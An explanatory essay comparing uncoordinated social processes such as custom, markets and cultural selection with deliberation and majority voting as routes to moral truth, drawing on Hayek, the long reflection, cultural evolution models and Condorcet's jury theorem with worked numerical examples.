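# Do uncoordinated social processes find moral truth better than deliberation?

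## What it would mean for a social process to find moral truth

Sometimes a group decides to change its moral views or rules, as when a parliament debates a law, a church council revises a doctrine, or a committee drafts rules for medical research. Moral views also change without a collective decision. A custom fades, or a gentler way of raising children spreads from one household to the next, and a century later most people hold a view that was never put to them for a decision. Philosophers, economists and political theorists disagree about which kind of change leads more reliably to correct moral views. Some trust deliberation, in which people exchange reasons to reach a better judgment together. Others trust undirected processes, such as custom, market exchange and the spread of ideas, whose overall result no one chooses.

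### Hayek's argument about knowledge

The case for undirected processes owes most to the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no central planner could know enough to run an economy well. A panel of experts might have the scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places: that a machine is idle, that a steamer will sail half empty, that a certain worker could do a harder job. The people who have this knowledge cannot send it to a planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

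Prices overcome the difficulty. In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears or someone finds a new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers use less of it, some switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of them know what started it, and nobody directs them. Hayek called a pattern like this, which arises from many people's actions without anyone designing it, spontaneous order.

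In the same essay, he extends the problem from prices to language and most of our cultural inheritance, where people follow rules they do not understand and so benefit from knowledge that none of them has individually. By 1979 he was applying the point to morality. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021) reproduces, he traced modern commercial society to shared opinions of right and wrong, and argued that its rules grew among people "who had little idea of what would be the consequence" if everyone followed them.

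The political economist Mark Pennington used this idea to argue against deliberation. In *Hayekian Political Economy and the Limits of Deliberative Democracy* (2003), he argued that markets let people reason with one another beyond what they can say in words. In *Hayek versus Habermas*, he explains that much of what people need to learn is tacit, and that they pick it up by watching how others live. When a collective decision replaces private choices, people have fewer examples to learn from.

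Extending this argument from economics to morals is harder than it looks, however. In the tin case, people already have their ends, and Hayek describes the task as using resources well for ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". Prices help people get what they want, but they carry no information about whether those wants are good. The price of tin rises just as far when the new use is a cruel one. Traders who misread the market also lose money, which gives them a reason to learn, while someone who is wrong about morality may lose nothing or may even profit. *Markets and Metis* (2024) compares Hayek with the political scientist James C. Scott, who shared his complaint about planners but thought that capitalist markets also simplify things in perverse ways.

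### The long reflection

The most ambitious plan for moral deliberation is the long reflection, proposed by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Humanity would first reduce its risk of extinction to near zero. It would then postpone irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems, while it worked out what is valuable. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which is a short time if humanity may last for billions. He argues for this because people have often been confident in moral views that were wrong. Aristotle, for example, was brilliant and morally earnest, yet he defended slavery. MacAskill expects later generations to find equally serious mistakes in present views.

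Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could reach or sustain a long reflection. Ending the danger of nuclear war, for instance, might require a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and whether to create either is a question the reflection was supposed to consider first. Once the pause began, any group that expected to gain greatly from exploring the galaxy first would have reason to break it, and the likelier a breach seemed, the less anyone would gain by waiting. Only authoritarian institutions could prevent that. Stocker also doubts that there is one answer to find, since some genuine values may be incompatible.

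Ord's own picture of the long reflection is less formal than these objections suggest. In a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai, he described it as a continuation of the messy improvement that philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have brought over thousands of years. He was wary of formalising it because a formal procedure might get stuck in traps. Dai is more pessimistic. He thinks that people, besides lacking time to think, are bad at philosophy, overrate their skill at it and are easily manipulated. He hopes that humans have somehow made moral progress anyway, and may continue to if nobody gains the power to derail it.

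### Who judges the undirected result?

Hayek's argument also yields an objection to seeking moral truth through deliberation. If moral knowledge is scattered among billions of people, much of it in habits they cannot explain, no assembly can gather it, however long it deliberates. But the objection creates a problem for those who raise it, because claiming that custom and markets hold more moral knowledge than an assembly is itself a judgment about moral knowledge as a whole. If no one can survey that knowledge well enough to plan, it is unclear who could judge that the unplanned result is good.

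Hayek never settled on a standard for judging which evolved rules are good. In a passage of *The Constitution of Liberty* that Econlib quotes, he advised people to keep to rules "which experience has shown to serve best on the whole", but someone must have judged what counts as serving best. Sabooglu and Langlois (1995), in *Knowledge and Meliorism in the Evolutionary Theory of F. A. Hayek*, observe that he never said which rules produce a beneficial order. He did deny that surviving traditions are "necessarily 'good'", since cockroaches have also survived for a long time. One sympathetic economist, who had discussed the draft of Hayek's last book with him in 1982, wrote in *Hayek and the Forces of History* that he could not share a "faith in the beneficent working of the evolutionary process".

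In the symposium that Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* introduces, the lawyer Timothy Sandefur argued that unless every lasting order is just, the idea of spontaneous order doesn't help us recognise an unjust one. Hayek thought that critics could work within a tradition by removing inconsistencies among its rules. Sandefur replied that judges in the slave states did this by declaring slaves a special class with rules of their own, which made the law more consistent but no less unjust.

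The legal scholar John Hasnas, replying in the same symposium, conceded that ethics needs a basis outside social evolution. He still preferred customary law to legislation, arguing that harsh rules provoke lawsuits, which give people occasion to try other rules, while rules that help people cooperate cause less conflict and survive. This process corrects only harms to people who can bring their complaints to court. Pennington (2017), in *Robust Political Economy and the Priority of Markets*, proposes that participants judge arrangements by leaving those they dislike. He was answering the political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson, who want democratic debate to decide where markets should rule. Judging arrangements by exit doesn't require anyone to have an overview, but it leaves out those who cannot leave, such as children and animals, and those who are harmed by an arrangement without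 being party to it.

A better defence is that recognising a good result takes less knowledge than producing one. A diner can tell that a soup is good without being able to cook it. Defenders of undirected processes then only need to claim that people can compare the ways of life that custom and trade have produced and pick out the better ones. This seems right, but it gives up the strongest version of the knowledge argument. People who can compare existing customs well enough to praise them can also meet and compare them through deliberation. People can also doubt planned inquiry without praising the alternative. The economist Robin Hanson criticises the long reflection, but he also argues in *More Fatal Conceits*, on Overcoming Bias, that many features of our shared culture are vulnerable to decay.

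### Three processes, and a test

"Undirected" covers two quite different processes, and both differ from deliberation.

Selection works on norms and ideas themselves, as some gain followers and others disappear. For example, children in a playground copy versions of tag that keep the game going, and the dull versions die out. The surviving versions are fun to play, but the process selects for fairness to the slowest child only if unfair games also lose players. Hayek's theory of cultural evolution, in which groups with advantageous rules grow and attract imitators, is a theory of selection.

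Independent aggregation uses voting or averaging to combine judgments that people formed separately. For example, visitors to a fair each write down a guess at the number of sweets in a jar, and the organiser averages the guesses. High guesses offset low ones, as long as they do not all err in the same direction.

Deliberation changes the judgments before anyone combines them. Suppose a family is discussing whether an elderly mother should move into a care home. A daughter knows what the doctor advised, a son knows that his mother dreads leaving her garden, and either may persuade the other.

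A general election mixes selection, aggregation and deliberation, which fail for different reasons. Selection can work even if nobody understands why a rule is good, but only if good rules are the ones that spread. Aggregation needs people who are already somewhat likely to be right on their own. Deliberation needs better reasons to be the ones that persuade. Evidence that one works is therefore not evidence that another does, and a defence of "spontaneous order" that moves from averaged guesses to ancient custom has switched from aggregation to selection.

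Arriving at a correct view is also not enough. A process tracks moral truth when it arrives at a view because the view is correct, so that it would have arrived at a different view had the truth been different. Suppose that a town comes to condemn child labour in its mills, correctly, just as new machines make children unprofitable. If the condemnation would have come forty years later had the machines come forty years later, then the town changed its view because of profit, and its moral views deserve no special trust on the next question.

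Many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been different, so no one can clearly imagine a world in which cruelty is right. A test of whether a social process finds moral truth therefore has to vary other things. A process passes if its verdict changes when we vary facts that matter morally, such as whether a practice hurts people, and stays the same when we vary facts that don't, such as who profits or whose army is larger. Some philosophers ask the same question about biological evolution, which may have shaped moral feelings for survival regardless of the moral truth.

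### Three readings of moral truth

What counts as finding moral truth depends on what moral truth is, and philosophers disagree about that. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, as claims about the distance to a star are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* entry describes realists who judge undirected change differently. Peter Singer thinks people find moral truth by reasoning their way out of inherited norms and loyalty to their own group, so progress comes in spite of evolution's blind forces. Thomas Nagel agrees that reasoning could always have shown that pain is bad, but thinks some principles, such as freedom of expression, became accessible only after centuries of political experience. Michael Huemer argues that societies have turned against slavery, torture and conquest in a coherent way, and that the best explanation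 is that the liberal values behind the shift are true. If Huemer is right, history as a whole has moved toward moral truth. Critics reply that people still dispute those values intensely. For any realist, a norm's age or popularity is at most evidence for it.

On another reading, moral truth is what people would endorse if they were informed and impartial. The philosopher Philip Kitcher describes an ideal conversation among everyone a practice affects, with full information and mutual sympathy; the justified solution is the one they would all accept. This definition favors deliberation, but only in its ideal form. In real meetings some people are absent and others hold power. Elizabeth Anderson, whose approach is close to Kitcher's, argues that argument alone seldom corrects the moral blindness of the powerful, and that protest movements often have to unsettle a norm before honest reflection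 begins. The standard is also less definite than it sounds. One commenter on Dai's essay points out that what a person reads first frames everything they read later, so slightly different versions of the same reflection could end in sharp disagreement.

On a third view, what is morally true depends on what makes lives go well. Hayek's argument is strongest on this view, because people know a great deal about their own lives that no committee does. The encyclopedia entry presents Hayek as measuring progress by how well social arrangements satisfy human desires, but satisfying people's desires does not always make their lives go well. Another commenter on Dai's essay observes that people can want what they do not enjoy, and enjoy what they do not approve of afterwards. Markets respond mainly to what people want. Knowing about one's own life also does not settle whose lives count, which was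 the main issue over slavery and is still disputed over animals.

If there is no moral truth, the question becomes which process solves the problems of living together, or changes people's values in ways they can accept. Kitcher, who does without a fixed goal, speaks of "progress from" a problem rather than progress to a destination. Much of the comparison between uncoordinated social processes and deliberation still applies. Someone who thinks people create values rather than discover them still has to distinguish persuasion from hypnosis. The discussion under Dai's essay illustrates this distinction with a man who leaves a conversation sincerely convinced of an absurd arithmetical claim.

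### What studies measure instead

Nobody has a list of correct moral answers, so researchers measure proxies for moral truth. Four proxies are common, and each biases the comparison between uncoordinated processes and deliberation.

Experimenters can score a group exactly on factual questions with known answers, such as a weight, a date or a distance, but the results may not carry over to moral questions. People who guess weights have no stake in the result and no common reason to err in one direction. Slaveholders had a stake in slavery and a shared reason to defend it, so averaging their separate opinions would only have reproduced their error. Success on factual questions therefore overstates how well aggregation in particular finds moral truth.

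Harm to the people who live under a norm is more closely related to moral truth, and researchers can count deaths, injuries and lost income. Counting these assumes that harm is what matters and that the researcher knows whose harm to include. The count can miss a humiliation that leaves no physical trace. It can also include a custom's visible harms but omit a danger that the custom prevents, which is the mistake Hayek feared reformers would make.

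One stand-in for moral truth is the judgment of later generations. They have the benefit of hindsight, and most people would accept their judgment on slavery. But the process being tested also shapes later generations. They would probably approve of whichever norms had won, so even aimless drift would look like progress in retrospect. Careless use of this stand-in would therefore count any surviving norm as correct. The philosopher Dale Jamieson, who starts from clear cases of progress such as the abolition of war and slavery, concedes that his list may reflect the bias of his own liberal culture.

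The endorsement of informed participants is the test closest to Kitcher's ideal. Organisers brief a group, let its members talk, and record what they think at the end. This test is biased towards deliberation, because participants judge an outcome they helped produce, using information somebody else selected. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work on moral reasoning raises another worry. People often look for arguments that support what they already believe, and a weekend of discussion can supply plenty, so participants may leave more confident but no nearer the truth.

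## Models of cultural selection: does what spreads tend to be good?

Whether good norms are the ones that spread depends on how norms pass from person to person, and theorists since Hayek have modelled several ways this can happen. In these models, a norm counts as good if the group that follows it grows or its members receive high payoffs, and no model includes a separate moral truth. This proxy suits the view that morality depends on what makes lives go well, though it won't satisfy anyone who thinks a thriving group can be wicked.

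### Hayek's theory of cultural evolution

Caldwell (2000), in *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution*, sets out the theory largely in Hayek's own words. A group takes up a practice by accident or for reasons nobody remembers. The practices that matter most are often prohibitions, such as rules against taking a neighbour's goods or cheating a stranger. People tend to resent them, because human instincts suit small bands that shared their goals and distrusted outsiders. Nobody works out what the rules do for the group as a whole, and hardly anyone could justify them. But groups that keep them grow in wealth and numbers, and replace or absorb the groups that do not. Hayek thought that religious or magical beliefs often kept a useful custom going until its advantages appeared.

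He argued that the world's present population depends on the rules of property and trade that had come through this process, and that discarding them would "doom a large part of mankind to poverty and death". Reason's *The Moral Glue* quotes him as adding that understanding cultural evolution should "shift the benefit of the doubt to established rules". But he denied that survival proves a tradition good, and he did not guarantee that each stage of civilisation would satisfy people more than the last. He also did not want to freeze the rules. The Cato Institute quotes him as saying that new factual knowledge had weakened the basis of traditional sexual morality, and that he was "entirely in favor of experimentation".

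The best-known objection is in the economist Viktor Vanberg's *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules* (1986), and *Was Hayek Right About Group Selection After All?* (Zywicki 2000) quotes it at length. Suppose that honesty makes a town rich. A trader who cheats shares in the town's wealth and also keeps what he gains by cheating, so he does better than honest traders, who then have a reason to copy him. The town's advantage over its neighbours therefore doesn't explain why anyone in it stays honest.

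Other critics likened Hayek to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that everything happens for the best. *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems* (Whitman, 1998) defended him by citing his statements that a nation may "destroy itself by the moral beliefs to which it adheres" and that some evolved laws may be so bad that legislators have to correct them. Whitman added that even biological evolution would produce perfect results only with endless time and an unchanging environment. Humans still have an appendix, and a harmful gene can spread because it sits on a chromosome beside a useful one. A false belief about nature might last in the same way if it is part of a religion whose practices help its followers.

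Denis (2002), in *Was Hayek a Panglossian evolutionary theorist?*, restores the context of Whitman's quotations from Hayek and concludes that Hayek is "Panglossian, as charged". After warning that evolved rules may do harm, Hayek blames "coercive interference" in cultural evolution. After his remark about nations destroying themselves, he adds that a free society would face "little danger" of this. In the passage on bad law, he says the usual cause is that a particular class has controlled it. In each case Hayek treats the process as sound and attributes much of the trouble to interference with it.

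Both are partly right. Whitman shows that Hayek expected imperfect results, and Denis shows that he still presumed the process to be benign. That presumption is the reason to give established rules the benefit of the doubt, so it needs support from an account of how norms spread.

### The routes by which a norm spreads

*The Fatal Conceit*, Hayek's last book, explains the success of rules by the growth of the groups that follow them. *The Evolution of the Market*, a short essay on the book, suggests looking at the survival of the rules instead. For example, a few villagers who fish and farm for themselves might start trading with a richer people nearby and prosper. Others imitate them, and soon everyone trades. If the trade leads them to fish until no fish are left, the village may end up worse off, but by then trading has spread because it benefited each person who took it up. The essay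 points out that many deadly viruses also replicate very successfully.

A norm can spread because its content appeals to people. This works well when adopters soon feel the effects in their own lives, as with a better way of dividing chores, and badly when the costs come late or fall on someone else. Appeal can also have little to do with a norm's purpose. For example, a lively sermon can attract people to a church whether or not its theology is correct. Boyd and Richerson write in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* that American churches that hired college-educated clergy tended to do badly, because the new ministers were good intellectuals but dull preachers with complicated doubts.

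Boyd and Richerson, who pioneered mathematical models of culture, also explain why people accept so much without checking it. Many inventors on two continents developed the ship's compass over centuries, and no sailor could have worked it out alone. To benefit from knowledge like this, people must usually assume that what those around them do is sensible. The same credulity leads them to adopt harmful beliefs, and evolution could not have removed it without losing the benefits.

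People also copy those who succeed. Nathan Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, discusses the basketball player Michael Jordan. Some men shaved their heads because Jordan did, although his hair had nothing to do with how well he played. Others bought the underwear that a company had paid him to endorse. Copying successful people spreads good norms when the norms caused the success and the success did not come at other people's expense, but people also copy managers who rose by undermining their colleagues.

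Copying the majority preserves whatever is already common. A newcomer who prepares an unfamiliar root as the locals do may avoid being poisoned, because earlier generations learned from poisonings how to prepare it. But copying preserves bad norms just as well. In a town where every family spends ruinously on weddings, a family that holds a modest one loses standing, even if everyone would prefer modest weddings. Vanberg argued more generally that once people have coordinated on a rule, they cannot usually be expected to drift to a better one without some deliberate effort.

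Powerful people can also impose a norm, which makes copying largely irrelevant. In 1492 the rulers of Spain ordered practising Jews to convert, leave or die. According to Cofnas, more than two-thirds of those who had not already converted became Catholic, at least in name. Few of them can have converted out of admiration for the queen. Rulers do not always have this much control. The biologist Richard Lewontin cited a rule of 1555 that let German princes choose the religion of their lands, but the princes mostly enforced the religion that already prevailed. An imposed norm is most likely to serve the people who live under it when those who impose it must also live under it.

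### Punishment can hold almost any norm in place

A town could deter Vanberg's cheat by fining him more than he gains from cheating. But Boyd and Richerson argued in a 1992 paper, which Cofnas discusses, that punishment can stabilise almost any norm, not just honesty. In later work with colleagues, they argued that most of the possible stable norms harm the group.

Suppose a village expects everyone to wear a heavy iron collar, and the discomfort leaves each wearer 2 units worse off a day. Neighbours fine anyone without a collar 10 units, and they fine anyone who refuses to help with the fining the same amount. Helping leaves a villager 1 unit worse off. Each villager does best by wearing a collar and helping to fine the others, whatever he privately thinks of collars. The sums would be the same if the custom were sharing meat or keeping the peace. Punishment therefore explains why a custom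 lasts without giving any reason to think it good, which makes the persistence of foot-binding and genital cutting less surprising.

In these models, good norms win in the end only because groups compete. Different groups settle on different norms, a few happen on beneficial ones, and those groups outcompete the rest.

### Competition within and between groups

Suppose 80 people in one group of 100 hold a norm, and 20 people in another group of 100 do, so half of the 200 people hold it. Each holder attracts 1.2 learners in the next generation, and everyone else attracts 1.0. But the norm also harms the group, so each group's total number of learners is multiplied by 1 minus 0.3 times the share of its members who hold the norm.

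In the first group, the 80 holders win 96 learners and the 20 others win 20. The multiplier is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.76, which leaves about 73 holders and 15 others. In the second group, the 20 holders win 24 learners and the 80 others win 80. The multiplier is 0.94, which leaves about 23 holders and 75 others. The table shows the combined totals for both groups, with the damage set at 0.3 and at 0.5.

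| | Holders | Others | Population | Share holding the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Next generation, damage 0.3 | 95.5 | 90.4 | 185.9 | 51.4% |
| Next generation, damage 0.5 | 79.2 | 84.0 | 163.2 | 48.5% |

When the damage is 0.3, the norm becomes more common while the population shrinks. At 0.5, its share still rises within each group, from 80% to about 83% in one and from 20% to about 23% in the other, but its overall share falls because the group with more holders shrinks so much. The norm spreads overall if the damage is below about 0.40, but any damage above about 0.17 shrinks a group in which everybody holds it. So a ruinous norm spreads at any damage between these two values.

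Even at 0.5, the harmful norm declines only temporarily. If the two groups stay separate and the same rules apply each generation, the norm's overall share falls for three generations, to about 46.6%, and then rises as the norm spreads through the second group. Competition between groups keeps a harmful norm down only while the groups differ, so something has to keep renewing the differences. New groups might form without the norm, for example, or people might leave the worse group for the better one.

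Zywicki describes a case of selection between groups. Egg farmers used to breed from the hens that laid the most eggs, but some of those hens laid the most because they bullied their cagemates. When breeders selected the most productive cages instead, egg production rose 160% in six generations, and the hens became less aggressive and died less often. So selection between groups can favour cooperation, and Zywicki concludes that how often it does so is an empirical question. He says this requires a norm that benefits the group, a way for the norm to reach new groups, and some control of free riders.

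The hens also had a breeder who selected for eggs, whereas human groups compete through war, migration, birth rates and imitation, none of which selects directly for good lives. *The Evolution of the Market* notes that success in war does not depend only on population, and that a badly run planned economy may still have an efficient army. *Is market liberalism adaptive?* argues that Hayek underrated tribal loyalty even by his own standard, and that the morality he favoured shows maladaptive tendencies. Even where competition benefits a group's members, it does not select for the welfare of the people the group displaces.

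Imitation is the gentlest form of competition between groups, and one laboratory experiment seems to show it. Cofnas describes how Gürerk and colleagues (2006) had volunteers play 30 rounds of a game in which each could contribute to a common pool. Before each round, players chose between a group that allowed members to punish one another and one that did not. Most chose the group without punishment at first. Free riding then undermined cooperation there, and the great majority moved to the other group, where contributions rose almost to the maximum. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich took this as an example of cultural group selection and as evidence that people cannot foresee which institutions will serve them best.

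Cofnas objects that the players could leave freely, had equal power and were not allowed to talk. He points to experiments by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues (1992), in which groups of eight shared a common resource and could discuss it. In two of these experiments the players could meet and choose rules before they began. Both groups quickly agreed on a plan and on fines for breaking it, and their net earnings averaged about 95% of the maximum. When the choice came halfway through the game, only two of four groups adopted fines, and many of those who voted against them had seen heavy fines wasted in an earlier experiment. The samples are small, and money earned in a game with a known best outcome stands in for moral truth. But the results undermine Henrich's inference, because people who can talk may work out beforehand what the players in the first experiment learned by ruining a group.

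### Hanson's worry about cultural drift

If good norms depend on competition between groups, it matters whether that competition continues. Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that it has largely stopped. Three hundred years ago, he says, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease soon replaced any that went wrong. These merged into a few hundred national cultures, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now rarely die. The environment also changes much faster, and people admire activists who push for large cultural changes. Technology and business methods still improve, because one person or firm can try something new. But norms that people can only change together now drift with little to correct them.

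Hanson thinks the result of drift is clearest in falling birth rates, and he suspects it is also causing rising mental illness, drug addiction and excessive regulation. He expects innovation to stall as populations decline. Insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, could then dominate within a few centuries. He considers remedies ranging from splitting the world into separate cultures to letting AI systems evolve their own, but finds none attractive.

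Hanson's history seems plausible in outline, though he doesn't measure how much selection there was then or is now. The step from "adaptive" to "good" is harder, because an adaptive norm is one that helps the group holding it to last. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk he gave in 2024, asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection has worked as it should. The losses that worried Hanson in the talk, such as the loss of liberal values, are losses by the standards of the dying culture.

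Hanson tells readers who don't care whether their culture is adaptive that maladaptive lineages disappear, so people who want their descendants to achieve anything need to have descendants. This makes survival a condition of achieving other things, but it doesn't show which things are worth achieving. A lineage could also survive by giving up the values its founders hoped to pass on. Hanson himself judges by more than survival, since he admits that bringing back poverty, war and disease might restore selection but considers this a severe drawback. His list of changes that drift may have caused includes less war and more democracy, which many people would be glad to keep.

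Whitman explains falling birth rates in Europe by distinguishing the selection of ideas by human minds from the selection of people by survival and reproduction. After industrialisation, having fewer children appealed to many women, and the idea spread even though those who acted on it left fewer descendants. Whether that was good depends on how the women's lives went and on what happens to a shrinking society, neither of which we can judge by counting descendants. Hanson is right, though, that escaping harsh selection does not make a norm good either. The fact that a value spread because elites admired it is no better evidence that it is good than the fact that it spread because its followers won a war.

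### Could selection track moral truth?

The philosopher Sharon Street argues against moral realism on the grounds that a moral judgment can survive without being true. Most people judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Natural selection explains this, since parents who felt that way left more descendants, and they would have done so whether or not the judgment was true. If moral truths are independent of our attitudes, as realists claim, Street thinks it would be an "incredible coincidence" for selection to have led us to them.

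Street was writing about inherited dispositions, but Cofnas applies the argument to culture as well. The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that the cultural success of a moral belief should count against it, at least when the belief had helped a community to survive and flourish. Cofnas replies that if people hold a belief because the societies that held it outlasted others, its truth played no part, whether it was passed on through genes or teaching. Parfit's point is stronger if morality is about making lives go well, because a process that favours flourishing communities is then at least sensitive to something that matters morally. But the communities that last may be flourishing only in the sense of growing and conquering, as the two-group example and the history of war both suggest.

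Cofnas then describes a way selection could have tracked moral truth. He draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early human bands resembled those of chimpanzees, with a dominant male and his allies in charge. On Boehm's account, the subordinate men joined forces and took control around 250,000 years ago. They agreed on rules against bullying, stealing and hoarding meat, and enforced them with gossip, ridicule, expulsion and sometimes execution. Over thousands of generations, people who found such rules easy to accept did better, and so humans evolved a conscience.

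Some of the evidence comes from twentieth-century nomadic foragers, who everywhere insisted on political equality among men. Other evidence comes from cut marks on animal bones. Marks from about 400,000 years ago run in many directions, while those from about 200,000 years ago suggest that one person carved the meat for everyone. Cofnas finds the theory plausible but acknowledges that scientists are far from agreeing on how morality evolved.

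If Boehm is right, some of our oldest moral rules came from deliberation rather than from an undirected process, and those rules then shaped what later generations found natural. If the early rule makers had used reason to recognise that everyone's interests deserve respect, their punishments would have favoured people who felt the same way, and our moral feelings would exist partly because they are correct. Cofnas calls this possibility realist social selection.

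He thinks the rule makers were probably not following moral truth, because self-interest explains their rules without any knowledge of it. Primates dislike being dominated. A man who could not expect to stay on top for long did better in a band with no ruler, and sharing meat insured every hunter against a bad week. A realist who says the rule makers were also following moral truth has to accept that this truth happened to coincide with what they already wanted.

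The foragers' rules also had gaps. They consistently protected the political equality of men, but the position of women varied greatly between societies, and outsiders often counted for little. Cofnas allows that a realist could attribute these gaps to imperfect knowledge, since nobody expects early humans to have got everything right. But we would also expect them if the rules followed the interests of those who had the power to make them.

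## Voting theorems: can a majority find the right moral answer?

Voting depends on people's judgments, whereas cultural selection can spread a good norm even if nobody judges it correctly. The mathematical case for trusting a majority begins with a theorem about combining independent judgments, which the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that one option is correct whatever the voters think, so it requires no proxy for moral truth. Whether moral questions have such correct answers is a separate problem.

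### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose n people choose between two options by majority vote, where n is odd so that they cannot tie. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same probability p of picking the correct option, that p is above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Theorists call p the voters' competence. The majority is right if at least (n + 1)/2 voters are right, which has the probability

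P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n, and the rest of the term is the probability that those k are right and the others wrong. With three voters of competence 0.55, all three are right with probability 0.166 and exactly two are right with probability 0.408, so the majority is right about 57% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001, over 99.9% of the time. In a group of 1,001, about 551 people are right on average, and that number usually varies by only about 16 in either direction, so it hardly ever falls below the 501 needed for a majority.

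If competence is below 0.5, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. At a competence of 0.45, the majority of 101 voters is right only 16% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 less than 0.1%. A large electorate is therefore almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong, and we cannot tell which from the vote alone. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, point out that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, Condorcet's premises imply a competence of either 0.6 or 0.4. They suggest that people inclined to trust their fellow citizens can trust a landslide more than a narrow win, because it is harder to believe that voters are right only 30% of the time than 49.9% of the time. But a landslide can also be a sign of bias. If a racially charged proposal passes by 90 to 10 in an electorate that is 90% white and 10% black, the result may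 reflect only the voters' race.

Condorcet also assumed that people vote for the option they believe is correct. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe how this can fail even among people who all want the right result. Suppose you are one of 11 jurors, and your own evidence points to guilt. Your vote matters only if the other ten split evenly. Then the evidence favours guilt by just six to five, which is too little to convict, so you vote to acquit. If every juror reasons like this, they all acquit a defendant whom each has reason to think guilty. Dietrich and Spiekermann doubt that many voters behave this way, since even a slight wish to vote honestly outweighs the tiny chance of casting the deciding vote.

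### When voters share evidence or a prejudice

Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from influencing one another. The economists still read the same figures and rely on the same theories. If the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the panel will be wrong.

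A common upbringing can also make moral judgments less independent. Suppose that everyone in a town learned as a child that leprosy is a punishment for sin, and the town votes by secret ballot on whether to let lepers into the market. Even though people vote privately, a thousand votes would mostly reflect that one lesson rather than a thousand independent judgments.

Even a little copying can make majorities unreliable. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter describes a model in which each voter follows an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. If voters who judge alone are right 55% of the time, large groups stay reliable only while the probability of following the leader is below about 9%. Above that, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is, so millions of voters are no more reliable than one.

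Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) repair the theorem by changing both of its main premises. They define the problem that a group faces as the correct answer plus everything that influences more than one voter, such as shared evidence, shared theories or a hot room. Once the problem is fixed, only private influences can vary, so it is reasonable to treat the votes as independent. But some problems include misleading evidence, so it is no longer reasonable to assume that voters are competent on every problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann assume instead that competence is at least as likely to be any given distance above one half as the same distance below it. For example, a competence of 0.6 must be at least as likely as 0.4.

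A majority can do worse than a single voter even when voters are right more than half the time on average. In one of their examples, each voter is right 99% of the time on the easy half of the problems and 49% of the time on the difficult half, so a single voter is right 74% of the time on average. In a very large group, the majority gets almost every easy problem right and almost every difficult one wrong, so it is right only about half the time.

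Under the repaired premises, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones, but they do not become infallible. As a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the problem is one on which each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the probability that it is one on which each voter is equally likely to be right or wrong.

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that a common prejudice affects every voter on a moral question, lowering each voter's competence from 0.6 to 0.4. These numbers meet the repaired premises, and average competence is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. The table compares this group with one in which everyone has a competence of 0.54 and votes independently, as Condorcet assumed.

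| Voters | Majority right, independent votes | Majority right, common prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 11 | 61% | 60% |
| 101 | 79% | 69% |
| 1,001 | 99.4% | 70% |

The common prejudice makes almost no difference in a committee of 11, but it makes a large difference in a big electorate, where the majority is wrong whenever the prejudice is present. Adding voters cannot raise the group's chance of being right above 70%, whereas reducing the chance of prejudice from 0.3 to 0.2 would raise it to 80%. The winning side gets about 60% of the vote whether or not the prejudice is present, so nobody could tell from the result whether prejudice had decided it.

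### Do moral questions fit the theorem?

In *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann defend democracy using Condorcet's theorem. They think the theorem applies to politics whether moral facts are independent of us, depend on a community's conventions, or depend on what the majority values. They add that the correct option need only be the better of those on the agenda, and that voters need only do slightly better than chance. But voters seem to fail one of the theorem's conditions under each of these accounts of moral facts.

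Suppose first that moral facts are independent of us, so they do not change with each election or at each border. If legislators were competent and the other premises held, parliaments with hundreds of members should nearly always agree. Yet some have legalised same-sex marriage, euthanasia or certain drugs while others have refused. Circumstances explain part of this, since a heavily indebted country may be right to spend less than a rich one. But if the members of the British parliament and the US Congress swapped seats for a few years, the British members would probably raise American spending on health care and shorten prison sentences, although America's circumstances would not have changed. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the legislators themselves, and many of them must be wrong.

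Democracies may come to agree in time, as they seem to be doing on same-sex marriage. But many also turned against immigration at about the same time, and their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

Suppose that the correct decision is whatever the community's conventions or the majority's opinions recommend. Legislators can then find the right answer fairly easily, for example by reading polls. But many of them vote with their party, for what they think is the national interest, or according to their conscience, so their sincere votes don't express their judgment of what the public wants. This account also makes it hard to criticise popular laws. If most people in a country want to ban same-sex marriage, it implies that the ban is correct there and that foreign critics who call it unjust are mistaken.

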